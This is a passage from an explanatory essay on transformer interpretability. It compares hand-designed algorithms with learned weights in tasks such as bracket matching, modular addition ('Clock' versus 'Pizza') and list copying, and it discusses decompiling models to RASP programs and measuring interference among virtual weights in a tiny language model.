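The designed and learned matrices are transposes of each other in the first layer but not in the second. Mixing up rows and columns in the notation would have affected both layers. In each layer, the large entries of the two matrices are in different blocks, so their cosine similarity is close to zero, about what it would be for two unrelated matrices.

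Someone who assumed that the trained model followed the design would also wrongly predict the effect of adding a causal mask to the first layer. The mask would leave the designed copying intact, because later positions attend to earlier ones in the design, but it would block the learned copying completely.

Still, both solutions first bring each item together with its number and then fetch the items in order. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail one includes, but their weights clearly differ. The example also comes from a single trained model, so it shows that training can find another solution but not how often it does.

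Alur and colleagues could read the learned weights from heatmaps, and they treat them as a second proof that the task is solvable. This goes slightly too far if we take the simplified matrices literally. Part 1 contains the shuffled sequence as well as the permutation, so an upper position that matches its number against part 1 would also match every lower position with a 1 in the same column. With random zeros and ones, about five of the ten lower positions would tie with the correct one and make the answer wrong. Since the trained model is almost perfect, other entries in its matrices presumably suppress these false matches, so the heatmaps show the main steps but not everything the model needs.

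### Matching brackets without a stack

In the permutation task, the learned solution at least resembled the design. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a task whose solutions can look nothing like the procedure people expect. They call a method myopic if it examines individual components, such as one attention pattern or weight matrix, without considering the rest of the model.

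The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets of several types. For example, ([]) is balanced but ([)] is not. Given the beginning of a string, a model has to predict which brackets can come next. The textbook procedure adds each opening bracket to a list, called a stack, and removes the latest one when it is closed. Hand-designed transformers imitate this with two layers. The first layer computes the type and depth of every bracket, and a head in the second layer attends to the last bracket that is still open.

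Wen and colleagues asked which other second layers would work if the first layer passed on only type and depth. Let o be the vector for an opening bracket, c the vector for the closing bracket that matches it, and q and q' the vectors for any two closing brackets. Their balance condition is:

```
(q - q') W_Q W_K^T (o - c)^T = 0
```

It requires the gap between the scores of two matching brackets to be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. Suitable value vectors can then make the pair cancel. For example, if the opening bracket always scores log 2 more than its partner, it gets twice as much attention, so the partner's value vector has to be −2 times the opening bracket's.

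The condition is necessary because a completed pair has no effect on which brackets may follow. If a pair did leave something behind in the attention output, inserting that pair thousands of times into a string would make the leftovers add up until they outweighed the contribution of the bracket that is still open, and the model could no longer predict the next bracket correctly. A model that predicts optimally at every length must therefore satisfy the condition, provided that its value vectors don't vanish after normalisation. Wen and colleagues also proved the converse for a construction with a six-layer feed-forward network after the attention.

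A stack-like pattern is only one of the many patterns that the condition allows. Even uniform attention, where each position attends equally to itself and everything before it, satisfies it. All scores are then equal, so the gap within each pair is zero, and matching brackets need opposite values. Let round brackets at the outermost level have the values r and −r, and square brackets one level down s and −s. For the string ([] the values add up to:

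```
r + s - s = r
```

Only the open round bracket remains, and the feed-forward network can compute from it that a round bracket may close next. Uniform attention divides the sum by the number of positions, but LayerNorm rescales the result. The model also needs a special start token, because without it a string and the same string written twice would have identical averages, although the second has twice as many open brackets.

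The whole query-key matrix can be zero in such a head. Anyone looking for a stack in this matrix would find nothing, even though the construction works for strings of any length whose nesting stays within the permitted depth. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and accuracy exceeded 99%.

### Forty random starts

To test whether training finds other solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested at most four levels deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

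For each type of model they used 40 random initialisations and compared the second-layer patterns on one fixed string. They measured the variation between two patterns by subtracting one from the other and adding up the squared entries:

| Model | Average variation between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer constrained to give only type and depth | 0.24 |
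| Purely random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

Patterns from two standard runs were almost as different as random ones. Constraining the first layer reduced the variation by about 90%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the constraint leaves training with fewer options. However, the figure of 0.24 applies to one way of encoding type and depth, and other encodings and learning rates led to visibly different patterns.

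These numbers describe attention patterns, not parameters. They rule out exact reparameterisation but don't measure how far apart the weights are, because a small change in the weights can move much of the attention when two scores are nearly tied. They also don't measure how far the trained models are from the stack design, since they only compare trained models with each other.

The trained models also differed from a correct design in their outputs. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, their accuracy was far from perfect, and models that violated the balance condition more strongly tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty for predictions that change when a block of nested, completed brackets is placed in front of a string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. So some of the variety in the 40 runs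 probably comes from imperfect solutions that agree on short strings, not only from different ways to compute the same function.

A familiar attention pattern can be just as misleading. If a transformer's final matrix is zero, its output is constant whatever the heads attend to. That case is artificial, but Wen and colleagues also found a trained four-layer model with over 96% accuracy in which every interpretable attention pattern suggested the wrong explanation. When a learned pattern matches a hand-designed one, researchers therefore still need to test whether the model uses the pattern.

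### What one weight matrix can reveal

Wen and colleagues also proved a result about the weights themselves, because supporters of weight inspection could reply that these problems only affect attention patterns. The result starts with a transformer that is much larger than needed and has random weights between −1 and 1, then prunes it by setting some weights to zero and leaving the others alone. For any smaller transformer with L layers and suitably bounded weights, a wide enough random transformer with 4L layers can almost certainly be pruned to approximate it.

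Only half the layers of the large network are needed to approximate the smaller one. Pruning makes the other half pass their input on nearly unchanged, and these pass-through layers can be anywhere in the stack. For any weight matrix in the large network and any two small transformers, such as one that matches brackets and one that sorts, we can prune the large network to approximate either transformer while keeping that matrix in a pass-through layer. The matrix can have exactly the same entries in both cases, so someone who saw only this matrix could not tell which function the network computes.

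This is an existence result, so it is weak evidence about ordinary trained models. Networks with an uninformative matrix exist among the pruned versions of very large random networks, but training does not produce networks this way. Gross and colleagues, for instance, found a single query-key product in their trained models that almost fully determined where the head attended. The theorem also applies to only one matrix at a time. Two networks that compute different functions must differ somewhere, so a person who could see all the matrices would have enough information to tell them apart.

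The theorem does justify caution about inferring a trained model's function from the presence of a designed matrix alone. The rest of the network may not use what that matrix contributes, or may use it for something else.

### One way or two ways to add on a circle

Research on addition also supports the second view. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that transformers learn to do this kind of addition by adding angles. Zhong and colleagues called the angle-adding procedure the Clock and reported that similar networks often use another, which they called the Pizza.

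Both procedures place the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The Clock adds the angles of a and b with the help of trigonometric identities such as:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) - sin(wa) sin(wb)
```

This requires multiplying one input by the other, which an attention layer can do because it multiplies values by proportions that depend on the input. The Pizza algorithm avoids this multiplication. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction.

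A clock face with 12 numbers shows how this works. The numbers 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees. Doubling this gives 120 degrees, where the 4 is. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on a clock. Their midpoint lies at 240 degrees, opposite the first one, and doubling 240 gives 480, which is 120 after a full turn. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza. Doubling an angle needs only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and feed-forward layers compute absolute values easily.

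The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. This shows up in the scores that the two procedures give to a candidate answer c:

```
Clock:                      cos(w(a+b-c))
Pizza:    |cos(w(a-b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b-c))
```

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of w, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

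Zhong and colleagues compared a network whose attention is always uniform with a standard one. After they isolated a circle in the uniform network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs. The similarity should be nearly perfect for the Pizza and lower for the Clock. It was 99% in the uniform network and 33% in the standard one. When they varied the mix of uniform and learned attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one procedure to the other.

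Many networks did neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did, so most of these models did not use the Clock. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

This evidence is less direct than the permutation example, because the researchers inferred the procedures largely from embeddings and outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the angle-doubling step by running the feed-forward layer on all possible inputs, but did not explain how the layer's weights double the angle.

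### The case for a single procedure

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are variants of one procedure. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

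Since 59 is prime, a network cannot split the problem into exact remainders. According to McCracken and colleagues, it uses approximate groups instead. Each neuron follows a wave of one frequency and responds to a group of numbers that are close together at that frequency. The correct answer is in the right group at every frequency, but a wrong answer usually falls outside it at some of them. In an idealised version, each frequency f adds cos(2πf(c−a−b)/59) to the score of answer c. With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer about 0.994. With the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in their uniform network, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

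McCracken and colleagues accept that the lower-level circuits can be very different. They compare these circuits to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their data differently, so their machine code has little in common. Their result therefore unifies the two procedures only at an abstract level, and the weights may still differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally at all. They examined all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together, where earlier researchers had mostly studied them singly. The input to such a neuron is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves are shifted by the same amount φ, with θ_a and θ_b as the angles of the two numbers, then:

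```
cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ)
  = cos φ (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) - sin φ (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)
```

The two brackets on the right are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. The neurons in the group therefore represent only the midpoint, however many there are. If their shifts were unrelated, they would represent a and b separately, on a surface shaped like a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle at this stage.

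Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and found the same disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation within a group. In a larger study of 703 trained models, the neurons in both types of network mostly had equal or nearly equal shifts. The distributions of where neurons responded most strongly differed by 0.03 between standard and uniform attention, on a measure where identical distributions score 0. The two most dissimilar architectures in the study differed by 0.29.

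The small difference between the two types was still statistically significant. On the test of how similarly the scores respond to both inputs, the distance was 0.78, which the paper's table labels as very strong. Some neurons in the standard networks also contained a wave in a + b, the quantity that the Clock computes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to attention acting as a weak source of multiplication. The standard networks seem to use mostly the Pizza's representation with a little of the Clock's, so the sharp division of 2023 seems overstated.

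This result partly weakens and partly supports the second view. Two procedures that looked unrelated turned out to share most of their structure when researchers examined whole groups of neurons, so some reported differences between learned and expected solutions may also disappear under this kind of analysis. But people had considered the Clock the natural procedure, and if the later analysis is right, the Clock poorly described even the networks that were thought to use it.

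### Reading several matrices together

Supporters of the first view can accept most of these findings and still defend inspecting weights. They reply that the failures come from looking at one component or insisting on one design, and that reading several matrices together can still reveal what a model does. Wen and colleagues allow for this, writing that their results do not contradict research that explains the whole circuit of a particular model.

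The permutation model supports the reply. Its first query-key matrix shows that the upper positions copy from the lower ones, but not what the copies are for. The second shows that each upper position searches for its own number, but not what it retrieves. The output matrix shows that the answer is in part 10, where the second layer puts the content that the first layer copied. Alur and colleagues needed all three matrices to work out the procedure, but they could do so even though it was not the one they had designed.

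Similarly, the bracket model with uniform attention has a blank query-key matrix, but its value-output matrix and the vectors that enter the layer would show that matching brackets have opposite values. Someone who compared these values across bracket types could discover the cancellation without knowing about the balance condition. The feed-forward network would be harder to read because it has to turn the remaining sum into a prediction.

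This reply supports inspecting weights more than it supports comparing them with a design. In both examples, researchers succeeded by following the data through the learned matrices, and a search for the designed ones would have failed. A design can still suggest what to look for, such as a copying step followed by a lookup. But when the learned weights don't match it, researchers should look for other procedures rather than conclude that the weights are unreadable.

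Wen and colleagues write that models do not typically converge to the intuitive solutions in constructive proofs, and their experiments on brackets support this. The single-layer regression models, however, reached their gradient-descent design in every reported run. These few small tasks are not enough to establish how often trained models depart from their designs in general.

The permutation model was also unusually easy to interpret. Its three matrices contain 5,700 numbers in total, and unlike an ordinary transformer, it keeps the content, the positions and each layer's output in separate, labelled parts.

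## The third view: translate the weights before reading them

An ordinary transformer lacks the labelled parts that made the permutation model easy to read. It adds everything into one residual stream, whose coordinates usually mean nothing individually. Supporters of the third view therefore think the raw matrices, even after alignment, are the wrong things to compare with a design. They first translate the weights into a form whose parts stand for things a person can name, such as a short program or a table of the direct effects that tokens and other components have on each other.

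### Writing a transformer as a program

Compilers such as Tracr turn RASP programs into weights. Recovering a program from trained weights is harder because training doesn't keep variables separate. Friedman, Wettig and Chen, in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), got around this by training a restricted kind of transformer that converts directly into code. On five of seven RASP tasks they found a program with over 99% accuracy, but the inputs had at most 16 tokens, and results got worse on longer inputs. The sorting program they recovered used various heuristics.

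In February 2026, Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues published a method for ordinary trained transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. The method first rewrites the model as a very long program, then removes everything the model doesn't need.

The rewriting starts from the two things that enter the model. Write t_m for the one-hot vector of the token at position m, and p_m for the one-hot vector of the position itself. If E and P are the tables of token and position embeddings, the residual stream begins as t_m E + p_m P. With M for the query-key matrix W_Q W_K^T, a first-layer score then splits into four parts:

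```
score(m, n) = t_m (E M E^T) t_n^T  +  t_m (E M P^T) p_n^T
            + p_m (P M E^T) t_n^T  +  p_m (P M P^T) p_n^T
```

Each product in brackets is a table with meaningful rows and columns. P M P^T contains a score for every pair of positions, and in the previous-token head it is the 4 by 4 block with ones below the diagonal. E M E^T contains a score for every pair of tokens. Changing the free matrix U or rotating the residual stream leaves all four tables unchanged, and their size does not depend on the model's width.

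In the program, each table becomes a "select" line. Two "aggregate" lines then average the tokens and the positions, weighted by the attention pattern. An elementwise line represents the feed-forward layer, and "project" lines turn every variable into scores for the next token. The program for a model with one layer and one head has 13 lines. Later layers treat each route through the earlier heads as a separate variable, much as a disentangled transformer does, so the program grows exponentially with depth. In the version used for pruning, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model with four heads per layer.

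LayerNorm prevents an exact translation because it divides by the standard deviation, after which the parts of the stream no longer simply add together. The method replaces this divisor with a constant, learned separately for each place where a component reads the stream. If this changes the model's predictions too much, decompilation fails.

### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give every connection a gate. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. Writing out millions of lines would be impractical, so the method first removes connections between whole heads and layers, then single routes, and finally individual query-key tables.

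It then tries to replace the remaining pieces with operations from a small library. For the tables, the library includes the identity matrix, which means "same token", and a shifted identity matrix, which means "one position back". For the feed-forward layers, it includes an operation that turns a vector into a one-hot vector with the 1 at the position of its largest entry. If nothing fits, the learned table stays in the program, simplified where possible, and a person has to interpret it. The library covered only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs.

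Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program's most likely token is the same as the model's at every position that counted in training. They treat a program as faithful if it reaches 90%, and choose the shortest faithful program.

### A recovered program beside a hand-written one

One of the tasks is to copy a list of different numbers. The input is a start marker, the list and a separator, and the model has to write the list again, followed by an end marker. A person who already has the previous-token head could solve this with one more lookup. Apart from the markers, the program recovered from a trained two-layer model does the same thing:

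```
by hand
  s1   = select(positions, "one before mine")
  prev = aggregate(s1, tokens)
  s2   = select(prev, "same as my token")
  next = aggregate(s2, tokens)
  output next

recovered from the trained model
  s1   = select(positions, "one before mine")
  a1   = aggregate(s1, tokens)
  s2   = select(a1, "same as my token"; other rule for markers)
  a2   = aggregate(s2, tokens)
  output softmax(scaled a2 + constant favouring the end marker)
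```

Suppose the list is 7, 2, 9. At the separator, the rule for markers finds the first number, 7. Once the model has written 7, the second lookup searches for a position whose previous token is 7 and finds 2. After 2, it finds 9 the same way. This two-step lookup is known as an induction head. No number follows 9, so the constant makes the end marker the most likely output. The recovered program matched the trained model on 94% of inputs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), had conjectured that transformers tend to learn algorithms that have short programs of this sort.

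Other recovered programs differ from the hand-written ones. Unlike the RASP sorting program of Weiss and colleagues, the one recovered from a one-layer model never computes a token's position in the sorted list. The largest entries in its query-key table are where the attended number is slightly larger than the current one, so each number mostly attends to the next larger number in the list. The feed-forward layer then sharpens the result to a single number. When the current number is the largest, attention spreads out, and the feed-forward layer converts this pattern into the end marker. This method suits a model that writes the sorted list one number at a time, but someone looking for the RASP program in its weights would not find it.

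Translating a model trained on one type of bracket, nested at most four deep, gave a program with uniform attention, one of the solutions that Wen and colleagues had derived for bracket languages. The head computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Since the marker occurs only once, its proportion serves as a unit for counting brackets. After two opening brackets, the proportions are 2/3 for opening brackets and 1/3 for the marker, so the depth is two. The feed-forward layer then allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end marker if it is zero.

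Programs can also show that two very different sets of weights do the same thing. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line translations both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. One model has a single layer and the other has four, so their matrices can't be aligned one by one.

### Where decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained small models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on up to 150. For each task, they concentrated on the model that coped best with the longer inputs:

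| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled, if it generalised | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Huang and colleagues attribute these to the models rather than the method, arguing that a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably has no short program to find. That is plausible, but on its own it would make the method hard to fault. The method also failed to decompile five languages that the models had learned well, and these failures are more informative. In these cases, replacing the divisor in LayerNorm changed the predictions too much. One of the five was brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of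 2, 4 and 12, so task difficulty does not explain that failure.

Whether a model can be decompiled is also less closely linked to whether it generalises than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten models from different random starts on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, and could decompile 56 of the 80. On a task where the model must find the majority symbol in each of three interleaved strings, none of the ten models generalised, but two were decompiled. On a copying task in which each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs only once, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

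In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues often recovered similar programs from models trained from different random starts. All ten models trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, and the ten sorting models gave two. Different pruning settings also gave related programs. For 17 of 21 models, every faithful version either included all the published program's connections or used only connections from that program. Readers can compare these versions on the project's website.

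A model for copying lists without repeated pairs changed its program during training while its accuracy stayed nearly the same. At step 3,300, it compared the current and previous tokens separately and added the two scores. Later, its feed-forward layer combined three neighbouring tokens into a single code and matched on that. Any comparison with hand-designed weights therefore applies to one stage of training, even if the model seems to have finished learning the task.

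### Virtual weights and interference

Translating the weights into a program is useful if the model follows a few clear rules. A language model has to predict many kinds of text, so researchers at Anthropic use a more general translation, into virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one component on another, obtained by multiplying the matrices between them. If F is the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, then E F contains one virtual weight for each pairing of an input token with a possible next token.

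These tables can be misleading because many components have to share few dimensions. Take five tokens in a two-dimensional stream, each of which should predict itself. The best a symmetrical arrangement can do is to spread their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If the final matrix uses the same directions, the virtual weights from the first token are:

```
to token:     1       2       3       4       5
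            1.00    0.31   -0.81   -0.81    0.31
```

Token 1 raises the scores of tokens 2 and 5 above those of 3 and 4 for no reason related to the task. A table that treats all four wrong answers alike would need a rank of at least 4, but a product that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most 2. Such unwanted entries are called interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist because components share dimensions and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

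### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic looked for interference in a real language model. The model has one layer with four heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. It has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices.

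The natural components of this model are its tokens, its 1,024 positions and its predictions. The 1,024 neurons of the feed-forward layer are less suitable because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward layer using 4,096 features, of which only some are active at a time. Ideally each feature has a single meaning. Let E now hold the token and position embeddings together, let R be the matrix that reads the stream into the features, and let S be the matrix that writes their output back. The virtual weights then form six families:

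| Connection | Product | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to prediction | E F | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | E R | 21.0 million |
| Feature to prediction | S F | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to prediction, through a head | E W_V W_O F | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | E W_V W_O R | 83.9 million |
| Attention scores between tokens or positions | E W_Q W_K^T E^T | 104.9 million |

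The last three families have a separate table for each of the four heads. The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. These tables, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the model's outputs exactly.

The chemical name ACETYLCHOLINE shows why the tables are hard to read. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The direct path from the input gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three paths. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

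### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a virtual weight matters. The first is effectiveness, which estimates how much the predictions change when one removes the weight. For a virtual weight w that points to a prediction j, the formula is:

```
effectiveness = 1/2 · w² · average of s² p (1 - p)
```

Here s is how active the source is, which for an input token is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise. The model's probability for j is p, and the average runs over the training text. Suppose a weight of 2 points to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 1 points to a token with a probability of 0.3. Whenever the source is present, their effectiveness is:

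```
larger weight:     1/2 · 4 · 0.0001 · 0.9999  ≈  0.0002
smaller weight:    1/2 · 1 · 0.3    · 0.7     =  0.105
```

The smaller weight is about 500 times as effective. Doubling the score of an implausible token hardly matters if other parts of the model push that score far down.

Effectiveness doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The second measure, helpfulness, is the average increase in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a positive value means that the weight improves the predictions. For weights that point to a prediction, Turner and colleagues derive:

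```
helpfulness = average of  log(1 - p (1 - e^(-s w))) + s w · [j is correct]
```

The square bracket is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. In the example, if the token with probability 0.3 is correct 30% of the time, the smaller weight has a helpfulness of −0.21 + 0.30, or about 0.09. If the other token is never correct, only the logarithm remains, so the larger weight is slightly harmful, at about −0.00009.

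The weight from "IN" to "utions" is of this harmful kind. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and whenever it has an effect, it makes the predictions worse. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "T" and "E" first and second. The top entries are now all plausible continuations in capital letters.

For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest virtual weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. But for a feature that detects the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. We therefore can't tell in advance whether the largest entries in a table are the important ones.

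Even correct readings of single weights can mislead. One feature was strongly active only on line breaks in blocks of code, yet its largest positive inputs came from positions. Position inputs through attention almost cancelled these direct inputs, so their sum was nearly constant. The weight from the line-break token was small. Attention detected that the text was code, while large negative weights from other whitespace tokens kept the feature from becoming active on them. To find this, Turner and colleagues had to consider two families of weights together and examine negative weights as well as positive ones.

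### How much can be removed

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, which they round to 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones hurt performance much more. Performance also suffered badly when they kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters.

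Interference is therefore common, but so are useful weights. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of per cent of the sample, which implies tens of millions in the whole model. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of original parameters. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million.

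In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and the top one in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle range, however, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. No gap in the scores separates useful weights from interference, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better way of ranking these weights would not help much, and that a readable model would need different components. For example, the tokens might be grouped by language or part of speech.

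### Why corrected matrices can still mislead

This result limits how much correcting matrices, as in the first view, can achieve. Forming products removes the free choices of U and N inside each head, and multiplying by the embeddings and the final matrix also removes any rotation of the stream. A few constant shifts remain. For example, adding the same vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves the stream unchanged. No such correction removes interference, because it is part of the function the model computes. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has the same value in every equivalent version of the model that keeps these embeddings' constants fixed. A large entry in a fully corrected matrix can therefore still be irrelevant to the model's task.

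The relative error used to compare two models has the same problem because large entries influence it most. Two models could have the same useful connections but different interference, since training may arrange their tokens differently in the stream. The error between them would be large even though they solve the task in the same way. A more informative comparison would weight each difference by its effectiveness, or remove ineffective entries from both models first. Neither method would be perfect, because effectiveness does not separate helpful from harmful weights in the middle range.

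A 2025 toy model whose correct connections were known in advance offers a partial check. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared several methods for ranking this model's 128 by 128 virtual weights. One method found a subset of weights with a lower loss than the complete model, so removing interference can improve a network. A different method best recovered the connections known to be important. The weights that improve predictions are therefore not always the ones in the intended design.

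### Does the translation reflect the model?

The quality of a translation depends on the components it uses. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues object that circuits found through such abstractions may partly reflect the abstractions themselves, and they train models with mostly zero weights to avoid this problem. The transcoder clearly has such limitations, since some of its features still respond to several unrelated things and it does not reproduce the feed-forward layer perfectly. Turner and colleagues add the part it misses back to the predictions, so the outputs stay exact, but nobody has explained what that part does, and it receives no effectiveness or helpfulness score.

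Turner and colleagues answer that interference already appears in the direct connections from tokens to predictions. Both ends of these connections are vocabulary entries, so no one had to choose or learn any features. This is a good answer to the charge that the transcoder created the interference, but it does not settle how many weights are needed, because Turner and colleagues expect that number to depend on the components.

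Decompilation faces a similar objection, that some of the agreement may come from fitting. Its first step is exact once the constant replaces LayerNorm's divisor, but the later steps fit new constants to the model's outputs and often split a feed-forward layer into newly trained pieces. Huang and colleagues reply that they test every simplification against the original model and keep the learned operation if no library entry fits. Average match accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% throughout the process, but two of the published programs fell to 80% and 86%, below the 90% standard, after library entries replaced their operations.

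Like any test of outputs, match accuracy cannot prove that the model uses the same procedure as the program. Decompiled programs have some advantage over explanations based only on outputs, because each line comes from a particular part of the model. They are also easier to test. For the copying program, one could change the stored previous token at one position and check whether the model then copies the wrong number.

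### All inputs or only the training data?

Both translations use data to decide which weights matter, so neither relies on the weights alone. Researchers disagree about whether this is a weakness. Some want a global explanation, which holds for every possible input. Others think a model's weights only make sense in relation to the text it was trained on.

Elhage and colleagues gave an early global account of one-layer transformers without feed-forward layers. They described each head by two tables, one for where tokens attend and one for how attended tokens affect the predictions. Each combination of an earlier token, the current token and a predicted token can be read as a rule called a skip-trigram. For example, an earlier "yes" might make "yes" more likely after a colon.

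Critics objected that the rules are not independent, because attention given to one token is taken away from others. Suppose a model has to answer "yes" after "say yes:" and "deny no:", and "no" after "say no:" and "deny yes:". If each word made its own fixed contribution c in favour of "yes", the model would need:

```
c(say) + c(yes) > 0        c(say)  + c(no)  < 0
c(deny) + c(no) > 0        c(deny) + c(yes) < 0
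```

The two inequalities on the left add up to the same four terms as the two on the right, so their sum would have to be both positive and negative. No set of independent rules can therefore do the task, but two attention heads can. If "deny" is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing; otherwise it attends to "yes" or "no" and copies it. If "say" is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing; otherwise it writes the opposite answer. Someone who read only the first head's rule for "yes" would miss that the rule doesn't apply when "deny" is present.

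Defenders of the global approach accept that the rules compete but reply that the tables still describe this competition completely. They want a global account mainly for safety, so that they can know what a model will do in situations unlike its training, where an explanation based on familiar data may fail. In an early investigation at Anthropic, for example, components that seemed to do arithmetic when given arithmetic expressions turned out to do other things on general text, and often those other things were their main function.

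Supporters of using data reply that researchers can distinguish a useful connection from an error only by checking it against the training text or some other standard. The entry for "IN" and "utions" looks like any other large entry until one checks which tokens follow "IN". They also point out that people who reverse-engineer ordinary software watch it run as well as read its code, and defenders of the global approach agree that this helps.

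A weight's effectiveness depends on the probability of its target, which varies with the prompt. In the earlier example, the weight of 2 had an effectiveness of 0.0002 because its target had a probability of only 0.0001. If an unusual prompt raised that probability to 0.3, the same weight would have an effectiveness of 0.42, about 2,000 times as much. An interference weight that hardly matters on the training data could therefore decide the output on unfamiliar text. A researcher who removes such weights can claim only that the remaining model explains behaviour on text similar to the training data.

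Huang and colleagues ran into the same issue with length. They took six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones, and looked for programs that matched the models only up to 50 tokens. Three of the models could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not. The three programs no longer matched their models on longer inputs, so they could not explain why the models failed there, which was what people most wanted to know.

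When comparing a trained model with a design, it is best to state which inputs the comparison covers. A translation based on training data can show that the model follows the design on familiar inputs. Predicting whether it will also do so on new inputs requires keeping the interference or testing those inputs separately.

### Larger models

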